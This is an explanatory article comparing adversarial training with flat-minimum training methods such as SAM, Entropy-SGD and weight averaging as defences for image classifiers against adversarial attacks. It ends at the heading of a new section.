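# Flat-minimum defences against adversarial attacks, compared with adversarial training

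## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and flat minima

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that label pictures, for example as "cat" or "truck". The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked pictures instead of ordinary ones. This gives real protection, but it is slow and makes the network less accurate on ordinary pictures. Another family of training methods steers the network towards flat minima, which are settings of its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) where small changes to the weights barely affect its performance. Researchers developed these methods to help networks perform better on new data. Some have since proposed them as a defence that would take less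 computation than adversarial training and would not sacrifice accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Image files usually store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. A change of 1/255 in one colour value is therefore the smallest that such a file can store, and a change of 8/255 is eight times as large, about 3% of the full range.

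An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define how large the change can be. The attacker starts from an image x that the model classifies correctly and looks for an image z that the model misclassifies. Every value of z must lie between 0 and 1, and the distance between x and z must not exceed ε, the perturbation budget. These limits make up the threat model.

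The distance needs a norm, a rule for turning 3,072 separate changes into one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value:

‖z − x‖∞ = max over i of |zᵢ − xᵢ|

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move all 3,072 values at once, each by up to eight steps. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length:

‖z − x‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (zᵢ − xᵢ)² )

Here the attacker has a total to spend and may put it all into a few pixels or spread it thinly.

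A given numerical budget allows much smaller changes to an image under the ℓ2 norm than under the ℓ∞ norm. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) reports some tests with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that budget moves each value by only about 0.6 of a brightness step. An ℓ∞ attack that uses its full budget of 8/255 on every value has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, nearly fourteen times the ℓ2 budget, even though 8/255 is a quarter of 32/255. A robustness figure therefore means little without both the norm and the budget.

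Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds, some of them perturbed within an ℓ∞ budget, and asked which ones were altered. Participants almost always missed changes of 1/255, but they spotted most of the altered images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. The photographs were larger than CIFAR-10 images, and the participants knew to look for tampering, but perturbations at the budget most papers use are clearly not invisible.

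### Finding adversarial examples

A network's loss, L(w; x, y), measures how badly the network with weights w does on an image x whose correct label is y. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. Training adjusts w to lower the loss. An attacker who knows the network keeps w fixed and uses the gradient ∇ₓL, which lists how fast the loss changes as each input value increases, to find changes to x that raise the loss.

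The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(w; x, y))

Every value moves by the full ℓ∞ budget, upwards where that raises the loss and downwards where it lowers it. Their explanation of why this works begins with a linear model, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, the attack shifts the output by εmn. No single input moves by more than ε, yet the total shift grows with the number of inputs, and images have thousands. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to share the weakness. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images. (The budget is large,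 but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people still read them easily.)

FGSM takes one large step and so relies on the loss being roughly linear across the whole budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(w; xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π pulls the image back if a step takes it outside the budget. For ℓ∞, the projection clips each value separately. For ℓ2, the attacker steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack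 using only gradients would do much better.

PGD can still fail, and then a weak defence looks strong. Croce and Hein traced many failures to the fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient rounds to zero on a computer when the network is extremely confident. On one published model, dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, was enough to make PGD far more effective. This is a case of gradient masking, where the attacker's gradients become useless although adversarial examples remain. Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

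- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It halves the step when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD-DLR is the same procedure with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which stays the same when someone rescales the network's output scores. The standard version aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
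- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and watches the network's outputs.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test. The robust accuracy measured with any attack is an upper limit on the true figure, since a better attack might make the model misclassify more images.

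### Adversarial training

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss small on unmodified data. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that problem:

min over w of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w; x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most on a given image, and in the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that do well on average (the E) even against that perturbation. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no attack within the budget can succeed on it. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD is used to approximate it, and the resulting robustness is an empirical claim rather than a guarantee.

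Training then runs in a loop:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network's current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the perturbed images with their original labels.
4. Update the weights and return to the first step, where the attack begins afresh because the network has changed.

The third step treats the perturbations as fixed, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the function is smooth and the maximum is found exactly. Neural networks meet neither condition, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

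Their CIFAR-10 settings, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps of 2/255 during training, became standard. Training takes more computation because each attack step requires another pass through the network. The strength of the attack used in training also matters, as networks trained on FGSM examples at large budgets learnt to resist those examples but had no robustness against PGD.

Training on random noise doesn't protect a model as well as training on attacks either. In MNIST experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on FGSM examples cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. The effects of random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses changes whose effects add up.

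The price is clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. The large network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 with standard training. With adversarial training it reached 87.3%, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka measured the trade at several budgets with AutoAttack, using a smaller network (ResNet-18) and a larger one (WideResNet-34), both of which they trained adversarially at 8/255:

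| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard training | 91.67 | 39.15 | 6.46 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 74.39 | 68.33 | 62.14 | 49.59 | 28.40 |
| WideResNet-34, standard training | 93.55 | 37.51 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| WideResNet-34, adversarial training | 83.85 | 80.07 | 75.96 | 66.31 | 45.52 |

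The smaller network lost about 17 points of clean accuracy and the larger one about 10, which fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that robust classification needs more capacity than ordinary classification. A common explanation for the loss is that images contain faint patterns that predict the label well but can easily be reversed by an attacker. Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore these patterns, which lowers its accuracy on ordinary images.

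The undefended networks classify no images correctly at a perturbation budget of 8/255, but they still classify more than a third correctly at 1/255. A modest defence may improve accuracy respectably at a small budget and not at all at the usual 8/255.

### Flat and sharp minima

So far the input has changed while the weights stayed fixed. Flatness describes how the loss behaves when the weights change and the training data stay fixed. The average loss over the training set is then a function of the weights, L(w). With a million weights, L(w) is a surface over a million-dimensional space, and training moves downhill on it until it settles near a minimum. The minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change a little in any direction, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. Researchers measure flatness in several ways.

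**Worst-case rise.** Allow any weight change v up to a size ρ and take the one that hurts most:

max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) − L(w)

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the best-known flat-minimum method, trains against a weight change of this kind.

**Average rise.** Draw v at random, for instance from a Gaussian distribution, and average:

Eᵥ[ L(w + v) ] − L(w)

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) uses a close relative, the loss averaged over Gaussian noise in the weights.

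**Hessian trace.** The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss surface along a set of perpendicular directions, and its trace is their sum. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026), for example, uses the trace.

The three measures are related. At a minimum the slope is zero, so for small v, L(w + v) − L(w) is approximately ½vᵀHv. The worst-case rise is then about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue, and the average rise under Gaussian noise of variance σ² per weight is about ½σ² times the trace. The worst-case and average rises can disagree, because a surface may be very steep in a few directions and flat in the rest. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) found this pattern in real networks. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, they reported that the loss around their sharp minima rose steeply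 only within a small subspace, around 5% of the whole space.

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) uses a simple formula for the trace in the last layer of a classifier. If h is the list of features that the layer receives for one image and p is the list of probabilities that the network outputs, the trace for that image under the cross-entropy loss is ‖h‖²(1 − ‖p‖²). When the network puts almost all its probability on one class, ‖p‖² is close to 1 and the trace is close to zero. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so a network that is confidently wrong about an image has the same small curvature in that layer as one that is confidently right.

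Another weakness of all three measures, which Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017, is that they can change even when the network's function does not. Suppose a toy network with two weights, a and b, outputs abx for an input x, and should output 1 when x = 1. The weights a = b = 1 and the weights a = 10, b = 0.1 both fit perfectly and give the same output for every input. With the squared-error loss ½(abx − 1)², however, the Hessian trace at x = 1 is a² + b², which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second. The same happens in real networks. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) rescaled the weights of an adversarially trained network, which changed its largest Hessian eigenvalue from 1990 to 505 or to 7936 without affecting its robustness.

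One fix is to measure each layer's weight changes relative to the size of its weights, as Stutz and colleagues do. Another is to use relative sharpness, the squared norm of a layer's weights times the trace of the loss Hessian for that layer. In the toy network, the layer that holds a has a relative sharpness of a² × b², which equals 1 in both settings.

### The original case for flat minima

In 1994 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, proposed an algorithm that searches for flat minima. It looks for weights with low error and a large surrounding box, whose sides show how far each weight can move before the error exceeds a tolerable level. They argued from information theory that weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely than at a sharp one, so the network takes fewer bits to describe. It is in that sense simpler, and simpler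 models tend to overfit less.

A test of flat-minimum search used 200 noisy points, in a task where no method can get below an error of 9.27%. Over ten runs, ordinary networks ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, while networks from the flat-minimum search ended between 0.00 and 0.25 points above it. The aim was generalisation, meaning good performance on new data of the same kind.

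Keskar and colleagues revived the idea for modern networks while investigating why networks do worse on test data when each training step averages over a large batch of examples. They trained each of six networks twice, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training set. Nearly all the runs fitted the training data almost perfectly, but small-batch training gave better test results for all six networks, by between 0.2 and 5.3 points. It also led to much flatter minima. For the network with the widest gap in test results, the worst-case measure (here the percentage rise in loss within a small box around the weights) was about 13 after small-batch training and 422 after large-batch training. The proposed reason is that the loss surface for new data is a slightly shifted copy of the surface for training data, and a small shift raises the loss much more at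 a sharp minimum than at a flat one.

This was a correlation, and later work disputed the cause. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes experiments in which the large-batch gap disappeared once the number of weight updates was adjusted. *Flatness and Generalization* shows that a guarantee covering every minimum with a trace below some limit becomes vacuous if the limit is too high. The link between flatness and generalisation is therefore plausible but contested.

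### Flat in the weights, flat in the input

The attacks described here change the image while the weights stay fixed. Robustness to them concerns L(w; x + δ, y), where the attacker chooses a separate δ for each new image. Adversarial training works on this loss directly, by lowering it throughout a neighbourhood of each training image. Flat-minimum training instead works on L(w + v; x, y), where a single change v to the weights applies to all the training images.

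Flatness with respect to the weights is easy to confuse with flatness with respect to the inputs because the vocabulary overlaps. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) calls one of its flatness conditions a "robustness condition", but the term refers to tolerance to errors in the weights. Keskar and colleagues tried adversarial training as a possible cure for poor generalisation after large-batch training. In their preliminary tests, it narrowed the gap in test accuracy but still left relatively sharp minima, a first hint that the two kinds of flatness need not occur together.

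The toy network's two settings compute the same function, so they respond identically to every attack, yet their Hessian traces differ by a factor of fifty. Raw flatness in the weights therefore cannot determine robustness. Any connection must depend on a measure of flatness that rescaling does not change, or on some regularity in the networks that training produces. Stutz and colleagues write that flatness in the loss on ordinary data "cannot be expected to correlate with robustness", and they measure flatness in the loss on adversarial examples instead.

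Other researchers see more in the idea that flat minima bring robustness. A network at a flat minimum tolerates small changes to its weights, but it is not obvious why it should also tolerate an image altered to deceive it. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that a change to the input corresponds, though not linearly, to a change in the weights. Their later paper, *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (2026), describes the link between flatness and robustness as a longstanding hypothesis whose basis had remained "largely informal and incomplete".

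## Training methods that seek flat minima

Flat-minimum methods modify stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a neural network. At each step SGD draws a batch of training examples, computes the gradient of their average loss, and moves the weights a short way downhill:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here η is the learning rate. The rule uses only the slope at the current weights, so it does not account for the width of the valley. Entropy-SGD and SAM change the objective so that wide valleys score better. Weight averaging keeps the same loss and combines several points along the training path. The choice of batch size and learning rate also affects flatness, without requiring a new algorithm.

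### Entropy-SGD

Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, replaced the loss at a single point with a score for the whole neighbourhood, which they call local entropy:

F(w) = log ∫ exp( −L(w′) − (γ/2)‖w − w′‖² ) dw′

The integral runs over all possible weight settings w′. A setting contributes more the lower its loss and the closer it is to w, so F is large when many low-loss settings surround w. Entropy-SGD minimises −F instead of L.

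For example, a valley in a single weight w might have loss c + ½hw², where c is the loss at the bottom and h is the curvature. At the bottom, −F equals c + ½log(h + γ) plus a constant. With γ = 1, a sharp valley of curvature 100 has a higher −F than a flat one of curvature 1 unless its bottom is lower by about 1.96. With γ = 100, the required difference falls to 0.34. The parameter γ, called the scope, sets the size of the neighbourhood. A small γ covers a wide region and strongly favours flatness, and as γ grows the objective approaches the ordinary loss.

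The gradient of −F is γ(w − ⟨w′⟩), where ⟨w′⟩ is an average of the settings around w, weighted by the same exponential as in the integral. Computing that average exactly is out of the question for a large network, so an inner loop estimates it:

1. Place an exploring copy w′ and a running average μ at the current weights w.
2. Draw a batch and move the copy: w′ ← w′ − η′[∇L(w′) + γ(w′ − w)] + a little Gaussian noise.
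3. Update the average: μ ← 0.25μ + 0.75w′.
4. After 5 to 20 rounds of steps 2 and 3, move the real weights towards the average: w ← w − ηγ(w − μ).

Such noisy gradient steps are called Langevin dynamics, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution. The term γ(w′ − w) pulls the copy back toward w. If two valleys of equal depth lie nearby, the wider one takes up more of the volume, so the average falls closer to it and the weights move toward it.

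Chaudhari and colleagues usually raise γ during training. On the MNIST digits, they started γ at 0.0001 and multiplied it by 1.001 after every update, so the search covers large regions first and finer detail later. In practice, they drop the factor γ from step 4, because a growing γ would counteract the usual decline in the learning rate.

Entropy-SGD improved accuracy on images little or not at all. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 had an error of 7.81% with Entropy-SGD and 7.71% with SGD. The theoretical argument for better generalisation is also shaky, because it assumes that the Hessian has no eigenvalues close to zero. Chaudhari and colleagues call this assumption "admittedly unrealistic", and about 94% of the eigenvalues were close to zero in a network they measured. Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2021), in *Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima*, later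 obtained consistent improvements over SGD on image classification with a refined training schedule. They also tested Replicated-SGD, which pursues the same objective without an inner loop by training several copies of the network in parallel and pulling them towards their common centre. As few as three copies make a significant difference.

### Stochastic weight averaging

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, reached flatter solutions by a much simpler route. They first train a network normally, for all or perhaps three-quarters of the usual time. Then they continue with a learning rate that stays constant or repeatedly falls and jumps back up, which keeps the weights moving around instead of settling. At the end of each pass through the data, or at each low point of the learning rate, they add the current weights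 to a running average:

w_avg ← (n · w_avg + w) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of settings already in the average. The final network uses w_avg. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals using statistics gathered during training. These need one more pass over the data, since the averaged weights never took part in training.

When Izmailov and colleagues plotted the loss around SGD's path, they found that the weights circled the edge of a region of good solutions without reaching its middle. Random scatter around a centre looks like this in a space with millions of dimensions, because nearly all the points lie at about the same distance from the centre. The method works because averaging the weights cancels much of this scatter. If the points are independent, the average of ten is only about a third as far from the centre as each point is.

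To compare widths, they moved in ten random directions from both the SGD solution and the averaged solution. Training loss and test error rose much more slowly around the averaged one. Its training loss was often slightly higher than SGD's, so it need not be an actual minimum, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes) improved by more than 1.3 percentage points on several networks. They attribute the gain to width, using the shifted-surface argument of Keskar and colleagues. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) gives a simpler explanation, that averaging reduces noise and may stand in for lowering the learning rate. The averaging rule doesn't measure sharpness, so the flatness could be a by-product of whatever improves accuracy.

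### Batch size and learning rate

The gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole training set, with a variance roughly proportional to one over the batch size. Each update multiplies this estimate, including its noise, by the learning rate. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) describes Keskar and colleagues' hypothesis about their large-batch results, which is that noise pushes the weights out of the basins around sharp minima until they settle in flatter ones.

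*Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) made this more precise by approximating SGD with a stochastic differential equation, which describes continuous motion under random shocks. In that model, the ratio of learning rate to batch size sets the strength of the noise. Experimental results approximately matched the model. Scaling the learning rate and batch size together changed little, and a higher ratio was associated with wider minima and better generalisation. However, the result depends on an assumption that ties the noise to the Hessian. Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, found that this assumption may not hold beyond a special case.

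The learning rate also limits sharpness for a reason that involves no noise at all. In a valley with loss ½hw², a gradient step gives

w ← w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

If the curvature h exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom of the valley by a factor below −1, so it overshoots by more than the last. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore prevents training from settling in a valley with curvature above 20, and a learning rate of 0.01 raises the limit to 200. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) extends the idea to small batches using batch sharpness, the average curvature of each batch's own loss in the direction of that batch's gradient. In image-classification networks trained with squared error, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and levelled off. The largest Hessian eigenvalue of the full training loss then stopped rising too, at a lower value,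 and smaller batches lowered that value further in every setting tested. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes a mechanism for the gap between the two curvatures.

There is therefore quite good evidence that small batches and high learning rates lower curvature. But the largest eigenvalue is sensitive to rescaling, so a lower value is weak evidence that the network behaves differently.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

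Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced, puts worst-case sharpness directly into the objective:

min over w of [ max over ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) ] + λ‖w‖²

The inner maximum is the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, and the last term is the usual penalty on large weights. The maximum equals the ordinary loss L(w) plus the sharpness at w, which is the amount by which the maximum exceeds L(w), so SAM lowers both. The motivation is a theorem that bounds the loss on new data, with high probability, by the same inner maximum plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ².

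The formula resembles that of adversarial training, but the adversarial perturbation is applied to the weights instead of the images, and there is one per batch instead of one per image.

Finding the exact maximum would be far too expensive, so Foret and colleagues approximate the loss near w by a straight slope:

L(w + v) ≈ L(w) + vᵀ∇L(w)

Among all changes of length ρ, the one that raises this approximation most points along the gradient:

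v̂ = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

Next comes the gradient of L(w + v̂), which the optimiser needs in order to update w. Since v̂ itself depends on w, the exact derivative has two parts, the gradient at the perturbed weights and a correction that involves the Hessian. SAM drops the correction to save computation. (In an initial experiment, keeping it made the results worse, which Foret and colleagues found surprising.) One update then runs as follows:

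1. Draw a batch and compute the gradient at the current weights.
2. Move the weights uphill along that gradient by a distance ρ.
3. Compute a second gradient at the perturbed weights, on the same batch.
4. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary step with the second gradient: w ← w − η∇L(w + v̂).

The two-weight loss L = ½(10w₁² + w₂²) curves ten times as strongly along w₁ as along w₂. At the point (0.1, 1) the gradient is (10 × 0.1, 1) = (1, 1), so plain SGD moves both weights equally. The gradient has length √2, so with ρ = 0.1 SAM's perturbation is 0.1 × (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.071, 0.071). SAM takes its second gradient at the perturbed point (0.171, 1.071), where it is about (1.71, 1.07). The component along w₁, the sharper direction, has grown by 71%, and the component along w₂ by 7%. With a learning rate of 0.05, SGD moves the weights to (0.050, 0.950) and SAM moves them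 to about (0.015, 0.946).

The example shows that the correction is stronger where the loss rises more steeply, but this loss has only one minimum, so the example can't show training settling in one minimum rather than another. In a network with many minima, the same correction tends to push the weights away from regions where the loss rises steeply.

Foret and colleagues recommend ρ = 0.05 as a default. Each SAM update needs two gradients, so they allowed SGD twice as many passes through the data. On a WideResNet with basic data augmentation (random flips and crops), SAM still cut the test error from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100. They also report robustness to label noise (wrong labels in the training data), which is unrelated to attacks on images.

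When Foret and colleagues split a batch across several processors, each processor computed its own perturbation, v̂, from its share of the images. This worked better than using one perturbation for the whole batch. They call the corresponding measure of sharpness m-sharpness, where m is the number of examples that share a perturbation.

### Rescaled and cheaper perturbations

The effect of a fixed radius ρ depends on how a network's weights are scaled. In the earlier toy network, which outputs abx and should output 1 when x = 1, the solutions a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function. Adding 0.1 to both weights of the first solution changes the output to 1.21 and raises the squared-error loss to 0.02. The same change to the second solution gives an output of 2.02 and a loss of 0.52.

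Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, remove this dependence by letting each weight change in proportion to its own size. Raising both weights by 10% gives 1.21 for either solution. Formally, adaptive SAM (ASAM) replaces the condition ‖v‖ ≤ ρ with ‖T⁻¹v‖ ≤ ρ, where T is a diagonal matrix that holds the absolute values of the weights. The same straight-slope approximation then gives

v̂ = ρ T²∇L(w) / ‖T∇L(w)‖

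and the rest of the algorithm is unchanged. (In practice a small constant added to T keeps weights near zero from being frozen.) On the two-weight example the effect is quite different from SAM's:

| Method, with ρ = 0.1 | Weights where the gradient is taken | Gradient used for the update |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | (0.100, 1.000) | (1.00, 1.00) |
| SAM | (0.171, 1.071) | (1.71, 1.07) |
| ASAM | (0.101, 1.100) | (1.01, 1.10) |

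The first weight is small, so ASAM barely perturbs it and makes the larger correction to the second. A direction with strong curvature doesn't count as sharp under ASAM if its weight is tiny.

Kwon and colleagues compared ordinary and adaptive sharpness with the gap between training and test loss, across networks trained with different settings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.17 for ordinary sharpness and 0.64 for adaptive sharpness. The improvement in accuracy was smaller. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet reached 96.34% with SGD, 96.98% with SAM and 97.28% with ASAM. Kwon and colleagues used a radius of 0.05 for SAM and 0.5 for ASAM on that dataset, but these values are not comparable because ASAM's radius is relative.

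*Efficient Sharpness-aware Minimization for Improved Training of Neural Networks* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2021) introduces Efficient SAM (ESAM), which keeps SAM's objective but reduces the work in both gradient computations. For the first, it perturbs only a random subset of the weights, about half, and enlarges their changes so that the perturbation equals SAM's on average. Any single perturbation is longer than SAM's, by a factor of about 1.4 if half of the weights are perturbed. For the second, ESAM uses only the examples whose loss rose most under the perturbation, typically half of the batch. Du and colleagues argue that these examples account for most of the sharpness. ESAM reduces the extra computation over SGD from 100% to about 40%, and its accuracy at least matched SAM's in all their main comparisons. *EMASAM* (2026) eliminates the extra gradient computation by building the perturbation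 from a moving average.

### What SAM's perturbation does in practice

SAM only approximately finds the worst nearby weights and lowers the loss there. *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) points out that v̂ is the worst perturbation for the straight-slope approximation, but generally not once curvature is included. In the two-weight example, v̂ points at 45° to the w₁ axis, whereas the worst point on the circle of radius 0.1 lies at about 29°, closer to the sharp direction. The difference in loss is small here, since the loss rises by 0.169 along v̂ and by 0.175 at the worst point.

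Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, question whether SAM lowers the loss at the perturbed weights, since it computes the second gradient there but applies it at the original weights. They plotted the loss around a ResNet-18 during training and found that, from the original weights, the second gradient points closer to the worst nearby region than the first gradient does. Stepping in the opposite direction therefore moves the weights away from that region more directly. In the example, the second gradient, (1.71, 1.07), also points much closer to the worst direction, at about 32° compared with 45° for the first gradient and 29° for the worst direction itself.

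The match is often rougher in real networks and varies during training. Taking several uphill steps before computing the second gradient can make it worse, because the path curves and the final gradient no longer describes the loss near the starting point. Chen and Zhou suggest this is one reason multi-step SAM has performed disappointingly. Their variant, XSAM, occasionally measures the loss in several directions and uses the direction with the highest loss.

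A separate dispute is whether SAM penalises curvature at all. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, expand the loss at the perturbed weights:

L(w + v̂) ≈ L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖ + ½v̂ᵀHv̂

The middle term depends on the length of the gradient and the last on the curvature. They argue that the middle term dominates for most of training, so SAM mainly penalises steepness and becomes sensitive to curvature only near the end, when gradients are small. At (0.1, 1) in the example, the middle term is 0.141 and the curvature term is 0.028. At (0.01, 0.1), ten times closer to the minimum, the middle term is only 0.014, but the curvature term is still 0.028.

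The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because the gradient of the middle term is ρH∇L/‖∇L‖, which contains the Hessian. This gradient accounts for the whole correction in the worked step, including the extra 0.71 in the sharp direction. Curvature therefore does influence SAM's updates early in training, but only through the direction in which the loss currently slopes, so a sharp direction with no slope has no effect. Wang and colleagues' alternative, LE-SAM, fixes the first-order rise in loss at a chosen value σ and sets the radius to roughly ρ = σ/‖∇L‖, so the radius grows as the gradient shrinks, up to a cap. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) also replaces the fixed radius with one that it adjusts at every step as the local sharpness changes.

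It is hard to establish which solutions SAM prefers in full networks, but Moon, Si and Yun (2026) did so for diagonal linear networks in *Minor First, Major Last*. In these networks, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each coefficient is a product of one weight per layer. With a single layer, SAM ends up with the same classifier as gradient descent. With two layers, the two methods behave differently even on a single training example with input values (1, 2). Gradient descent comes to rely on the larger value. SAM eventually does too if its loss falls to zero, but it can rely mainly on the smaller value first. Moon and colleagues attribute this to the division by ‖∇L‖ in the formula for v̂. If training stops before SAM shifts to the larger value, as it may in practice, the result differs from what the long-run theory predicts.

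They also analyse a version of SAM that limits the largest change to any weight instead of the total length of the perturbation. In this version, the perturbation subtracts ρ from each positive weight. In a two-layer network, coefficients built from weights that start below ρ shrink to zero and the others grow, so the starting values can determine which inputs the network uses.

Moon and colleagues were not studying attacks, but in their toy example SAM can favour the less robust solution early in training. A classifier that uses only the input of size 2 withstands any change smaller than 2, whereas one that uses only the input of size 1 fails once the change exceeds 1. Real images may well behave differently, since the size of an input value is a poor guide to how reliable a visual pattern is.

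The theory of why SAM generalises also does not yet match how SAM is used in practice. Sun and Lin (2026), in *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, prove a bound on the gap between training and test loss for wide networks with one hidden layer. Their main theorem requires the radius ρ to be at most 1/(ηT²), where η is the learning rate and T is the number of training steps. For 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, ρ can be at most 0.0000001, while the usual value is 0.05. The theorem also permits ρ = 0, which is ordinary gradient descent, so the bound cannot show that SAM does better.

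### A proposed defence using ordinary training settings

All these methods were designed for accuracy on unmodified data. In *Adversarial Robustness through Wide Local Minima*, an undated poster on the website of Innopolis University in Russia, Khritankov, Veprikov and Smirnov propose flat minima as a defence against attacks. They hypothesise that wider minima give better robustness and that suitable training settings are enough to reach them. Their method is to train for longer, with smaller batches, higher learning rates or both, while watching for the point at which training stops converging. It uses neither SAM nor Entropy-SGD and does not change the data or the network.

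The experiments use a convolutional network on MNIST and test it with FGSM, the one-step attack, at a budget of 0.3. The reported accuracy on attacked images is 96% after training with Adam (a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight) and 89% with SGD, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. The poster compares these figures with about 81% for two earlier defences "on a similar task", so the attacks may have differed.

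These results are remarkable for a network that was never trained on attacked images, and better than Goodfellow and colleagues achieved by training on FGSM examples, even though their perturbation budget was smaller. But FGSM is the only attack the poster names, and long training can make it fail without making the network robust. This would be gradient masking, where the network becomes so confident that the gradient rounds to zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. Testing the network against PGD with a loss that doesn't vanish in this way, or against an attack that uses no gradients, would show whether the results come from robustness or gradient masking.

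Even if the robustness is real, flatness may not be the cause. Batch size, learning rate and training time affect the size of the weights and the network's confidence as well as the width of the minimum, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of flatness.

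## Mathematical arguments linking flat minima to robustness

Arguing that flat minima make a network robust requires a way to convert changes in the image into changes in the weights. This conversion is exact for a single linear layer, and most of the mathematical work is an attempt to extend it to deep networks.

### Rewriting an input change as a weight change

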